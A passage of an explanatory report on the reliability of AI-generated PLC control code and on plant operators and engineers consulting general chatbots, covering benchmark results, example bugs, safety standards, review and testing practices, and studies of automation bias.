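For GPT-5.5, the check accepted programs covering 1,393 of the 1,419 cases. Of these, 289 failed the task without a violation, 215 failed it with a violation, and 16 completed it with a violation. In total, 520 of the 1,393 cases (37.33 per cent) were bad. The check is weaker than a compiler and far weaker than a test on a simulated plant, so a plant with a serious test procedure should let through a much smaller share.

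### Results on easy and hard tasks

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96 per cent of easy cases and 84.09 per cent of medium ones, but only 24.51 per cent of hard ones. On the hard tasks it committed safety violations in 65.12 per cent of the motion-control cases that reached the simulator and 32.24 per cent of the material-handling cases. On easy tasks the corresponding figures were 1.67 per cent and zero. The other models had the same trouble with hard tasks:

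| Model | Success, all tasks | Hard motion control: success / violation | Hard material handling: success / violation | Execution Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.65% | 15.97% / 65.12% | 27.87% / 32.24% | 37.33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.17% | 4.86% / 75.00% | 17.21% / 32.37% | 30.68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.42% | 11.81% / 62.96% | 22.13% / 54.77% | 33.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.19% | 0.00% / 72.50% | 4.37% / 53.10% | 49.50% |
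| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.27% | 0.00% / 50.00% | 1.64% / 61.70% | 46.86% |
| GPT-4o | 2.18% | 0.00% / 37.50% | 0.00% / 57.14% | 87.67% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash has the smallest Execution Gap but isn't clearly the best model, because the gap is measured only on cases that pass the check. The check accepted 82 per cent of Gemini's cases, against 98 per cent for GPT-5.5. A model could get an excellent score even if most of its programs failed the check, as long as the few that passed worked.

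Some failures are easier for a plant to notice than others. If a program never finishes its job, somebody will see the machine standing still during the first trial. More time would rarely have helped, since doubling the final deadline raised GPT-5.5's overall success rate by only 1.34 percentage points. Programs that finish the job but commit a violation are more worrying, because an engineer who checks only whether the job gets done would accept them. GPT-5.5 had 16 such cases among 889 successes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 71 among 758, or about one in eleven.

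The small jobs an engineer is most likely to give a chatbot, such as the valve sequence at the water plant, resemble the easy and medium tasks more than the hard ones. The results on those tasks are good enough to be useful, but they may also make engineers careless. About one easy case in six failed, yet an engineer who has seen five programs work may not test the sixth very thoroughly.

### The gripper that lifts too early

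Kim and colleagues illustrate the Execution Gap with a gripper that has to secure a workpiece before a lift raises it. The generated program tells the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then starts the lift. In simplified form, the decisive line looks like this:

`Lift := CloseGripper AND WaitTimer.Q;`

`WaitTimer.Q` becomes true when the waiting time is over. The commands are in the right order and the program passes the preliminary check, but the gripper needs time to close after it receives the command. In one of PLCWorld's gripper tasks, the specification allows the gripper 0.10 to 0.20 seconds to get hold of the workpiece. Suppose the program waits 0.15 seconds, or 15 scans of 10 milliseconds each. A gripper that needs 0.12 seconds has the workpiece by then, and the lift works. One that needs 0.18 seconds, which is also within specification, is still closing when the lift starts,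 so the lift leaves the workpiece behind.

The remedy is to wait for evidence instead of time:

`Lift := CloseGripper AND Holding;`

`Holding` is a sensor input that becomes true only when the gripper has the workpiece. With this line, the lift starts after 12 scans in one case and 18 in the other, give or take a scan, and nobody has to guess the delay. A longer fixed wait, say 0.25 seconds, would also have worked for both grippers until wear made one slower than that.

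This is the same mistake as the five-second wait for the lye valve. If the valve normally opens in four seconds, the engineer's first two trials go well. But if it takes eight seconds on a cold morning, the pump runs against a closed valve for three seconds. A switch that reports when the valve is open would have prevented this, provided that the engineer mentioned the switch in her prompt or noticed that the code ignored it. Many PLC programmers have surely written fixed waits without AI too. PLCWorld is useful here because it varies the response times, which a quick trial on one good day doesn't do.

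### Generating and verifying

Kim and colleagues found no consistent gain over asking GPT-5.5 once when software checked the code and sent it back for repair before use. They adapted four published systems that do this (LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, SemaPLC and Yang and colleagues' AutoPLC) and ran all of them with GPT-5.5. In the matched run, the single request succeeded in 61.10 per cent of cases, AutoPLC in 63.00 per cent, and the other three in 52.85 to 57.93 per cent. All of these differences are within the statistical uncertainty. All four systems also had a larger Execution Gap than the single request.

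AutoPLC shows that successful compilation is weak evidence that control code is correct or safe. Its final programs compiled in CODESYS for 94 of the 100 tasks. In 179 of those tasks' 452 cases (40 per cent), the program still failed the task, violated a safety constraint or both.

Two of the systems go further and use formal verification, in which software tries to prove mathematically that a program always obeys stated properties. The proofs often didn't finish. The Agents4PLC verifier, limited to two minutes per attempt, ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks. It confirmed all the properties on only 11 tasks, but the programs for those tasks did very well, with 37 successes in 40 cases and no violations. This may be because verification works when it finishes, or because the verifier only finishes on easy tasks. Kim and colleagues warn that the groups contain different mixes of tasks,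 so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. The systems were also adaptations with limited budgets, and the researchers had to rebuild Agents4PLC partly from its paper, so the original developers might get better results.

### When the code and its test share a mistake

The three failures among those 40 cases appear to come from a single program, which Kim and colleagues examine in detail. The program controls a gripper that has to release a workpiece onto a waiting receiver. The input X22 becomes true when the receiver has received the workpiece, but the generated program treats it as a signal that the receiver is ready, and opens the gripper only if X22 is true. X22 can't become true until the gripper opens, so in the simulation the gripper held the workpiece for all 1,600 scans under each of the three operating conditions.

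The verifier passed this program because Agents4PLC had also used the model to write the properties, and these contained the same misreading. One property required X22 to be true whenever the program opened the gripper before the end of the job, and the program satisfied it. In the plant, X22 can become true only after the gripper has opened, so the property made the job impossible. The verifier could not detect this because it had no model of the plant and allowed X22 to take any value at any time, including true before the gripper had opened.

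Agents4PLC derived the properties from the task description without looking at the code, yet both went wrong in the same place. The high-pH cut-off at the fictional water plant had a similar weakness, because it used the same averaged reading as the pump. An engineer who asks a chatbot for a routine and then asks the same chatbot for tests risks getting the same mistake in both, and so may the user of a built-in assistant that offers to write both. She could reduce this risk by writing her own description of what each signal means and when it changes, and checking the tests against it.

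This error was harmless because the gripper held on and nothing fell. But if the misread signal had meant "tank full" and the code had treated it as "tank ready to fill", the mistake could have caused a flood. Kim and colleagues present the gripper error as one way a program can fail and don't estimate how often it happens.

### How far the results reach

PLCWorld's percentages are not error rates for working plants. Its tasks are synthetic and based on manufacturing equipment, which differs considerably from a system that doses lye at a water treatment plant. Nobody has compared the simulated responses with measurements from real machines, and the simulator ignores contact forces and deformation. The difference between easy and hard tasks also reflects the number of inputs and outputs, in addition to how many jobs share equipment. An easy motion-control task has about 9 inputs and outputs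 on average, and a hard one has 128.

In the main comparison, each model got one request per program, with no tools and no chance to revise. A real engineer would usually run the code, see the lift rise without the workpiece and ask for a correction, which should help a lot. But PLCWorld also gives the models a complete description of every signal, response time and safety rule, which a hurried engineer may not provide. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

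Some of the models are already out of date, including GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has replaced. GPT-4o, from 2024, succeeded in 2.18 per cent of all cases, so the gains have been large and the 24.51 per cent on hard tasks may soon rise. The gripper example should stay relevant for longer, because a model can only write a program that waits for the right sensor if somebody has told it that the sensor exists.

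The study lacks a human baseline, which is its most important omission for judging exposure. Four practitioners with at least five years' experience reviewed the task descriptions, and the researchers' reference programs succeeded under all 473 conditions without a violation, so the tasks are solvable. But no group of engineers wrote the same programs under the same rules. Engineers on a first attempt, without a machine to test on, would certainly fail some of the hard tasks too. If they failed half of them, GPT-5.5 would still be much worse than the people it might replace, but if they failed three-quarters, a plant that used it would get about as many faulty first drafts as before, and get them much faster.

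## The checks between generated code and a running plant

The main objection to worrying about AI-written control software is that plants review and test their programs whoever wrote them. These checks exist because human programmers make mistakes too, and a fault does no harm if somebody catches it before the plant runs the code. On this view, it shouldn't matter that an engineer used a chatbot and told nobody. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* uses similar reasoning when it asks whether generated code has the 16 properties, such as completeness and freedom from ambiguity, that the safety standard IEC 61508 lists for software in general.

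Past accidents give the objection some support. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 control-system incidents. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was an inadequate specification in 44 per cent of them and a change after commissioning in 20 per cent. Design and implementation, which presumably includes coding errors, accounted for only 15 per cent. In *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, Marszal also blames most software failures on specifications. He is a safety consultant and has long served on the US committee for the process-plant safety standard.

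But 34 incidents is a small sample, and HSE's *Out of control* (2003) acknowledges that the analysis dates from the booklet's first edition in 1995. Chatbots also make these categories harder to separate, because an engineer who types one sentence into a chatbot has written the specification, and the model fills in whatever she left out.

### Compilation

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* shows how many faults remain in code that compiles. Researchers at Beihang University in China built its benchmark, CycleBench, from 301 Structured Text programs in public repositories and earlier research. For each one, a model gets a description of the task and a list of inputs and outputs, and writes its own program. The evaluator runs this program and the original on the same inputs and compares every output after every scan. The full benchmark has 684 test scenarios and 61,424 scans. The median original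 has 29 lines, two inputs and two outputs, about the size of a routine an engineer might request from a chatbot.

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, with four methods: a single request and adapted versions of three published systems that repair compiler errors. The program compiled in 83.99 per cent of the 9,632 outcomes but matched the original on every scan in only 72.07 per cent, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled did not fully match. With a single request, the success rate fell from 87 per cent on tasks whose original program had at most 20 lines to 49 per cent on those with more than 80.

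Compilers mostly caught malformed statements and declarations. To see what they missed, the researchers examined 157 programs, written by five of the models, that compiled and ran to the end but produced wrong outputs. A reviewer attributed 43 of these failures to the way the program updated its outputs, 35 to arithmetic or boundary conditions and 25 to timing or the order of calls. Nine were initialisation errors, like the list of zeros in the fictional water plant's averaging routine.

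CycleBench is strict, since one wrong output on one scan counts as a failure. Three of the 157 failures were only numerical discrepancies. Like PLCWorld, CycleBench has no human baseline.

### The shift register

One of GPT-4o's failures involves a shift register, a row of stored bits that all move one place along when a signal arrives. This one has four bits, Q0 to Q3. At each signal, the program should copy a new value, D0, into Q0 and pass the old values of Q0, Q1 and Q2 one place along. The original program starts at the far end. In simplified form:

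`Q3 := Q2; Q2 := Q1; Q1 := Q0; Q0 := D0;`

GPT-4o's program makes the same assignments from the near end:

`Q0 := D0; Q1 := Q0; Q2 := Q1; Q3 := Q2;`

A PLC executes these statements in order. By the time the second statement copies Q0, Q0 already holds the new value, so all four bits end up equal to D0. This is what happened in the test:

| Scan | Event | Correct Q0–Q3 | GPT-4o's Q0–Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
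| 11 | Set all bits to 1 | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift, with D0 = 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | Hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset all bits to 0 | 0000 | 0000 |

The program compiles and finishes with the right outputs. If a bottling line used it to track rejected bottles through four positions, with a 1 for each reject, a single good bottle entering the line would erase the marks of the rejects ahead of it. The line would then ship those rejects.

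The researchers also measured how many of the 157 failures they would miss by checking fewer scans. Checking only the final scan missed 98. Checking every fifth scan, plus the first and last, missed 34, and this number ranged from 19 to 44 depending on where they started counting. Plant engineers often have to work with coarser data. Chang and Khan (2026) say in *Trace2ST* that plant historians typically store one sample per second. If a controller's scan takes 100 milliseconds, that is one scan in ten, and checking every tenth scan missed 47 failures.

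Many of these brief errors would do little harm in a slow process. In 115 of the 157 failures, the outputs were never wrong for more than five scans in a row, and a pump that adds lye to a large tank would hardly react in that time. In another CycleBench case, a motion-activated light came on one scan late, which nobody would notice. Brief errors matter more when a downstream device retains their effect, such as a counter or a circuit breaker that trips and stays open.

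### Generating several programs and choosing one

The Beihang researchers also tried to get better code out of the same models. Their method, CycleGen, has the model write a set of tests from the task description. The model then writes five programs in a separate context that doesn't include the tests. If a program fails to compile, the model tries once to repair it. CycleGen then runs the tests on every program that compiles and selects the one that does best.

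This raised the share of correct programs from 74.63 per cent with a single request to 83.31 per cent. Most of the gain came from having more attempts, because taking the first of the five programs that compiled, without repairs or tests, gave 79.94 per cent. GPT-5.5 gained only about two percentage points. CycleGen also processed more than nine times as much text as a single request, and generating eight programs instead of five increased the amount of text by another 38.8 per cent without improving the result.

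CycleGen also raised the share of programs that compile from 84.93 to 94.89 per cent, but with either method about 12 per cent of the programs that compiled were wrong. An engineer who checks only that the code compiles would therefore accept about the same proportion of wrong programs with CycleGen as without it.

The model's tests were unreliable too. In a trial on 24 tasks, the researchers ran 138 of the model's test suites on the original programs, which were correct by definition. Sixty-three of the suites rejected the original at least once. An engineer who trusted such tests could end up repairing code that already worked.

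### Code review

IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, requires a competent person who did not take part in the original development to review a safety program and its documentation. A good reviewer would probably spot the reversed order in the shift register within a minute. She would be much less likely to catch the five-second wait for a valve that needs eight seconds, because the code doesn't show how fast the valve is.

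A reviewer often asks the programmer why a line is there, and an engineer who pasted the line from a chatbot may not know. Her own reading of the chatbot's code is not an independent review, though she may feel that she has reviewed it, because she took part in the development by describing the task and choosing the answer. Even in safety projects, roles are often less separate than the standard suggests. Marszal says that at integration firms the person who writes the code has very likely written the specification too.

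There may also be more code to review. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI assistance cut PLC development time by an average of 45 per cent in internal projects at the robot maker KUKA. As an illustration, if engineers spent all the saved time writing more code, they would produce about 1.8 times as much, and reviewers would have no more hours to check it. The 45 per cent figure comes from internal reports, several of the paper's authors work for KUKA, and the engineers may have spent the saved time on testing.

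### Simulation and formal verification

In a simulation, an engineer can test situations that would be dangerous or slow to create in the plant, such as a stuck valve or a sensor that fails during a restart. Simulation can catch mistakes in timing and sequence that someone reading the code would miss. It can't reveal a fault in a branch of the program that nobody runs, and if the engineer sets the simulated valve to open in four seconds, the five-second wait will pass even if the real valve takes longer.

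Chang and Khan's experiment shows that a program can reproduce a recorded run exactly and still behave differently from the original on other inputs. They asked Claude to reconstruct 47 PLC programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs, and 43 of the reconstructions reproduced the recording exactly. When the researchers tried inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, average agreement with the originals fell to 83 per cent of scans, and one pulse generator dropped from full agreement to 13 per cent. For 31 of the imperfect programs, they gave Claude a second recording that included rare behaviour, and agreement on new inputs of this kind rose from 80 to 98 per cent. Claude had no written requirements, so it had to infer whatever the recordings left out. A plant that accepts a program after one normal day of operation likewise lacks evidence of how the program handles rare conditions.

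Formal verification can cover branches that nobody thought to test, because a proof applies to every possible input. In *A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers*, Salari, Enoiu and colleagues applied it to 13 program units from a real brake control system and verified all of them. An AI model helped draft the material for the verifier, but people had to work out the final properties and fill in missing details about the vendor's function blocks. The researchers also reduced each timer to whether or not it had expired, so a proof of this kind would not reveal that five seconds is too short for the valve.

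*Towards Automatic Generation of Fail-Safe PLC Code Compliant with Functional Safety Standards*, by Germinario, Fernández and Blanco, describes a method from the particle physics laboratory CERN that starts with a table showing which sensor conditions should trigger which actions. Conventional software, with no language model, translates the table into a safety program and also derives test cases and formal properties from it. The tests and properties can catch a mistake in the translation. But if an engineer puts a cross in the wrong cell, the program, tests and properties will contain the same error, just as a chatbot that misinterprets a signal can repeat the mistake in the tests it writes.

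### Acceptance tests

A factory acceptance test takes place before delivery, usually where a vendor or integrator has assembled the control cabinet. The version in IEC 61511, as Marszal describes it, mainly covers the safety controller, including its program, input and output cards, and power supply. The test plan includes performance and power failures. A similar test of the ordinary dosing controller could have exposed the problem in the averaging routine, because the routine's list of zeros causes trouble as soon as someone switches the power off and on again.

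The factory test normally leaves out the plant's own sensors and valves. Engineers test those during site acceptance, after installation, when they can watch the real lye valve open. That test would reveal the problem with the five-second wait if the valve happened to be slow that day.

IEC 61511 allows a project to skip the factory test. Some companies build the cabinet on site, for example, though Marszal stresses that they must still do the same checks there. The factory test also applies to a defined version of the program, so passing it is no evidence about code that an engineer pastes in a year later.

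### Management of change

Changes to a plant already in service should go through management of change, in which somebody works out what else each change could affect. For the averaging routine, an obvious question would have been which other parts of the program use the pH reading. The high-pH cut-off does, and a careful reviewer might have objected to feeding it the same average as the pump, even without knowing that a chatbot wrote the routine.

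Plants rarely repeat every test after a small edit, so they depend on a correct analysis of what the edit affects. Marszal says they must thoroughly test everything the change affects, but not necessarily the whole program. Tu and colleagues use a stricter rule in SemaPLC, where any edit to the code cancels all earlier test results, because even a small change to a starting value can affect several checks. Repeating every test is easy when software can do it automatically, but expensive for a water utility that has to send someone to operate the valves.

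At an old plant, a reviewer may have no earlier source code to compare with the new code. Chang and Khan say that PLC source code often becomes unavailable over the decades, because people lose it or only a compiled version survives.

Plants also bypass the procedure. An article from SOE, a British engineering body, quotes a safety speaker who cited changes to automation systems without proper planning or validation as an example of poor supervision. HSE's figure for changes after commissioning suggests that this was a problem long before chatbots. Chatbots make it more tempting to bypass the procedure because they can provide a plausible fix at night, when the integrator's office is closed.

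### Stricter rules for safety programs

A plant with a safety instrumented system has protection even if all the checks on its control program fail. In the fictional plant, a separate pH sensor and a valve that shut off the lye at pH 9.5 would have stopped the averaging routine's overdose, whoever wrote the routine. They would not have responded to too little lye, or to any other fault for which nobody had specified a limit.

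IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Both use safety integrity levels, from 1 to 4, to express how reliable a safety function has to be. A level 1 function may fail up to one in ten times the plant needs it, and a level 3 function fewer than one in a thousand. Certified safety controllers detect most of their own faults, but Germinario and colleagues point out that this self-checking does not cover mistakes in the user's program.

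IEC 61511 therefore has requirements for the program as well. Engineers must be able to trace it to written safety requirements and must test all its parts, including its response to failures. They should also write it in a language with a restricted set of operations, usually ladder diagrams or function block diagrams, or else follow the much longer rules of IEC 61508. Control Design's *Which IEC 61131-3 languages are best for programmable safety controllers?* explains that operations such as AND, OR and basic timers are easy to analyse. Germinario and colleagues note that safety programs can't use floating-point numbers, so the averaging routine could not run in one without changes.

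Testing can still be fairly light for small programs. Neuron Automation's *Recommendations for LVL-workflow* allows users of its safety software to combine module tests with the test of the whole application if the program is simple enough.

IEC 61508 also regulates the tools, which it divides into three classes (EL-Sayed, 2024, *IEC 61508*). A T1 tool, such as a text editor, can't affect the finished code. A T2 tool helps test the code, so it may miss a fault but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the code. By this definition, a chatbot that writes PLC code belongs in T3. The user would then need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation, and would have to qualify each new version. It's hard to see how anyone could do this for a general chatbot, which has no specification for PLC code and which its supplier can update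 at any time.

Manufacturers include similar rules in their manuals. Rockwell Automation's *Application Development and Testing* says the company's own programming software has the necessary certification, but users must assess any third-party tool that automatically generates logic for import. Nobody can assess a tool without knowing that an engineer used it, so unrecorded AI use in a safety program is a fault even if the code contains no errors.

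The third edition of IEC 61508, as EL-Sayed presented it in 2024, comes closer to the objection because it considers how well the user can detect a tool's errors. If the user can detect them directly in the tool's output, a code generator needs no qualification at the two lower levels of safety impact and only the lowest grade at the two higher ones. Otherwise, the required grade rises with the safety impact, up to the strictest of four. The drafters apparently accept that good checks on the output can replace most of the evidence about the tool, though the user would still have to classify the tool and show that the checks work.

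Authorship also matters when new code replaces a block with a long record. According to Marszal, IEC 61511 requires a justified pedigree for reused library functions, which can come from earlier use. EL-Sayed calculates how much failure-free use it takes to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that software fails less than once in a million hours on average:

`t = -ln(0.05) × 1,000,000 hours ≈ 3,000,000 hours`

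This is about 342 years of use on one controller, or four months on a thousand. New code from a chatbot may look just like the library block, but it has no hours of use, and neither does new code that an engineer writes by hand.

Nuclear plants have stricter checks. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) explains that the nuclear standard IEC 60880 requires protection against errors introduced by translation tools. Framatome, a reactor supplier, uses verified software to turn function block diagrams into code and a certified compiler to translate that code for the controller. A chatbot could influence the diagram, but an engineer could not easily paste the chatbot's code into the finished program.

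AI is nevertheless reaching safety engineering. Computer&Automation's *AI Tool for Safety Engineering* describes an extension to Neuron's software that generates Structured Text from safety requirements, converts it into function block diagrams and writes test cases. Marszal calls it "absolutely inevitable" that language models will generate ladder logic and function block diagrams too. If the same model writes both the control program and the safety program, it could make the same error in both, and running them on separate hardware would not prevent this.

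### Ordinary control code

These rules do not apply to most of the code in a plant. According to *Software Safety, Traceability, and Cybersecurity Routing*, an individual's online reference page, code that reduces a risk falls under a safety standard, while other control code only has to follow the programming-language standard IEC 61131-3. The page is a weak source, but its distinction fits the scope of IEC 61511, which covers safety instrumented systems. The dosing program at the fictional plant would therefore get whatever review and testing the utility, its contracts and its local regulator require.

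The regulator may require extensive checks where an accident could be very serious. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* calls for safety specifications and records of acceptance tests from companies with major-hazard sites, and for detailed inspection where a safety instrumented system is the only thing that reduces a risk. At a site that keeps such records and tests its ordinary control code properly, it should make little difference whether an engineer or a chatbot wrote a routine.

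A small utility may have one technician who looks after the PLC and nobody else on site who can read Structured Text. Human coding errors were a risk there long before chatbots, but a technician who couldn't program had to call the integrator, who knew the language and might have tested the change first. Now the technician can get working code from a chatbot in a minute. The technician may also ask for a small script that runs on an office computer, reads the historian and sends new set points to the controller. If the utility's change procedure covers only PLC programs, nobody will review the script.

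AI could also make checking less work. Marszal points out that people find software tests tedious and skip steps, while an automated test can run overnight and include the full wait for a 30-minute timer. He suggests having AI write the test script, which an engineer can read before it runs the same way every time. His company sells software for managing safety requirements and promotes automated testing, but his argument is sound for plants that have a written specification and a spare controller to test on. The small utility may have neither. Nobody seems to have counted how many changes to control code skip review or testing, at small utilities or anywhere else.

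## Operators and engineers consulting general chatbots

An operator can change a set point in seconds, and nobody compiles, simulates or reviews the new value first. The checks on control code therefore do little to stop a bad set point suggested by a chatbot. Other safeguards have to catch it, such as the operator's own doubts, a limit in the SCADA software or a second instrument.

### One consultation at night

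An operator at a fictional water plant was alone on shift at two in the morning when he raised the pH set point on a chatbot's advice. He had typed in the alarm, the pH reading of 7.0 and the set point of 7.8, and mentioned that the lye pump was running.

The advice fitted the question, but the sensor was dirty, and the question left out everything that could have revealed this. The chatbot's only live reading was the one he typed. It had no access to a second pH meter at the reservoir, which showed 8.2, or to three days of historian data in which the pump gradually sped up while the river stayed the same. It also had no record of changes to the site. In spring the utility switched to lye of twice the strength, so any increase in pump speed now adds twice as much lye. The chatbot also lacked the plant's current alarm procedure, a PDF on the utility's own server, under which operators must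 test a hand sample before they change the dose.

Many chatbots would probably have suggested checking the sensor first, but the operator can't rely on getting that advice. CISA notes that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question may get a different answer the next night.

A wrong answer does not always cause harm. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses, and a hand sample would have shown the true pH within minutes. The SCADA system could also reject any set point above, say, 8.5, if someone has configured that limit. The high-pH cut-off is less useful because it relies on the same dirty sensor. If the sensor reads 1.2 too low and the cut-off acts at 9.5, the water has to reach a true pH of 10.7 before the pump stops.

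An engineer who asks a chatbot on an office computer why a pump vibrates usually has more time to check the answer than an operator who asks on a phone while running the plant. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) makes a similar distinction for nuclear plants. Bye, who works on the Halden project, an international research programme based in Norway, defines the control loop as everything that directly influences the plant's state in real time, including the operators. Maintenance and other offline work are outside it, although a mistake there can leave a hidden fault that matters later. By this definition, the operator's phone is arguably part of the control loop while he acts on the answer, even though it isn't connected to the plant's network.

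### How common such use is

General surveys suggest that unapproved use of AI at work is widespread. ITPro reports that 49 per cent of workers surveyed by BlackFog, a security vendor, admitted using AI tools without approval, often sharing sensitive data with free versions. This is weak evidence about control rooms, where shift operators probably work under stricter procedures than office staff, though they also have phones and long, quiet nights. TechRepublic's *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* offers the plausible opinion that staff under a ban will still find a way to use AI, if only to look something up on their phones.

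The evidence from medicine is more direct. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes clinicians increasingly turning to language models for help with diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, researchers interviewed trainee general practitioners in Germany who use such models. Most had come across invented or contradictory information, and three recalled a case in which the output could have strongly influenced them. Participants also thought that people with few colleagues at hand would find a model more useful and be more likely to accept its suggestions without checking. The same is presumably true of an operator alone at night. But interviews with a small group of trainees can't show how many doctors do this, let alone operators.

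Power and nuclear organisations tend to publish work on official tools. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* (Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster) mentions GridOptions, an AI-based tool in use at the grid operator TenneT. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes an exercise in which regulators, operators and developers discussed a hypothetical AI application. IFE, the Norwegian institute where Bye works, lists a talk on reducing nuclear operators' overreliance on AI support in the programme of an October 2026 meeting (IFE, 2025). None of this would show whether operators consult general chatbots on their private phones. To find out, a regulator would have to ask operators directly, and probably promise not to punish anyone for the answer.

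### What people do with wrong advice

Researchers have studied more closely what professionals do after receiving a wrong answer. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on automated output. The recent language model trials described below all involved doctors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the closest study to the night shift, because participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot. The study ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could see ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations. The other half could see recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants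 consulted the recommendations.

The average score was 84.9 per cent with the normal recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three of the six cases contained no planted error, so the drop in score on the other three was presumably about twice as large. A real chatbot would probably be wrong in fewer than half of cases, so the trial shows how people respond to errors but doesn't measure how often they would encounter them.

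Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used an assistant that makes its own mistakes. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw the assistant's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and the physicians corrected nearly five mistakes for every new one they made.

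In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the citations supported the wrong answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. The same could happen in a plant, where operators may find a chatbot more convincing if it quotes a pump manual, even if the manual is for a model the utility has since replaced.

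Two numbers determine how much harm such advice does: how often it is wrong when the person would otherwise have been right, and how often the person then gives way. For Chanda and colleagues' physicians:

`48/736 × 17/48 = 17/736 ≈ 2.3 per cent of decisions`

Neither factor carries over directly to a control room. A chatbot with no information about the plant might well be wrong more often than an assistant with a library of dermatology texts. How often operators would defer to it probably depends on how easily they can check its answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. Operators have an advantage in checking because they can test a water sample, whereas a doctor working from a written case can't examine the patient.

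Past success also makes people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers got 82.3 per cent of the mammograms right when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. An operator whose chatbot has been right about spreadsheets and valve types for a year has had much longer to build up trust in it.

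Other studies found little harm. In a trial of an AI model for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's output in only 0.6 per cent of observations, and only 0.2 per cent met a strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real consultations, in which a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. These results suggest that a validated tool used in its intended setting does much less damage than the planted errors did in Pakistan, but a general chatbot on a private phone doesn't fit that description.

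Warnings about a chatbot's reliability can help its users. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw the chatbot's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But someone has to build such warnings into the software, and the chatbot on an operator's phone does not have them.

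The evidence most relevant to operators concerns older automation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in aviation and in monitoring tasks missed problems that an automated system without AI had failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Researchers have also had participants run a simulated formaldehyde plant with an AI aid, but the aid was purpose-built and the aim was to see whether it reduced their workload and errors. Researchers could study how operators treat a general chatbot by repeating the Pakistani trial in a plant simulator, with alarms instead of patients.

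### Plant documents on outside servers

The operator got a bad answer partly because he gave the chatbot so little information. He could have uploaded the alarm procedure, the PLC program, a drawing of the dosing system and a photo of the control screen. Each would have made a useful answer more likely, but uploading it would also have given a copy to an outside company.

CISA advises against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by an outside party. It gives priority to protecting engineering configuration data such as network diagrams, logic diagrams and asset inventories, which have lasting value and are very useful to attackers. Pressure and flow readings go out of date quickly, but a model may preserve them if a supplier trains it on them.

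In the summer of 2025, CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded contracting documents to ChatGPT. They were marked "for official use only", but none was classified. According to Politico's sources, as reported by ITPro, security software designed to prevent disclosure raised warnings, and an internal review followed.

CISA says its acting director had permission for short-term, limited use of ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", Hansen reports in *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*. Coyer's *Cyber chief turns to ChatGPT as public AI tools tempt executives* also reports a temporary exception to the agency's block. According to three officials cited in TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, he had personally asked for the exception soon after he arrived in May.

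Being allowed to use ChatGPT does not necessarily mean he was allowed to upload those documents. The dates also don't match, since Hansen writes that he reportedly last used the tool in mid-July, while Politico reported warnings as late as the first week of August.

The case became known because the agency's software detected the uploads. An operator can photograph a screen with a personal phone without triggering a warning. CISA recommends logging traffic to AI services and inspecting prompts for sensitive data, but a utility can do this only on its own network and devices.

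### An agent in the engineer's session

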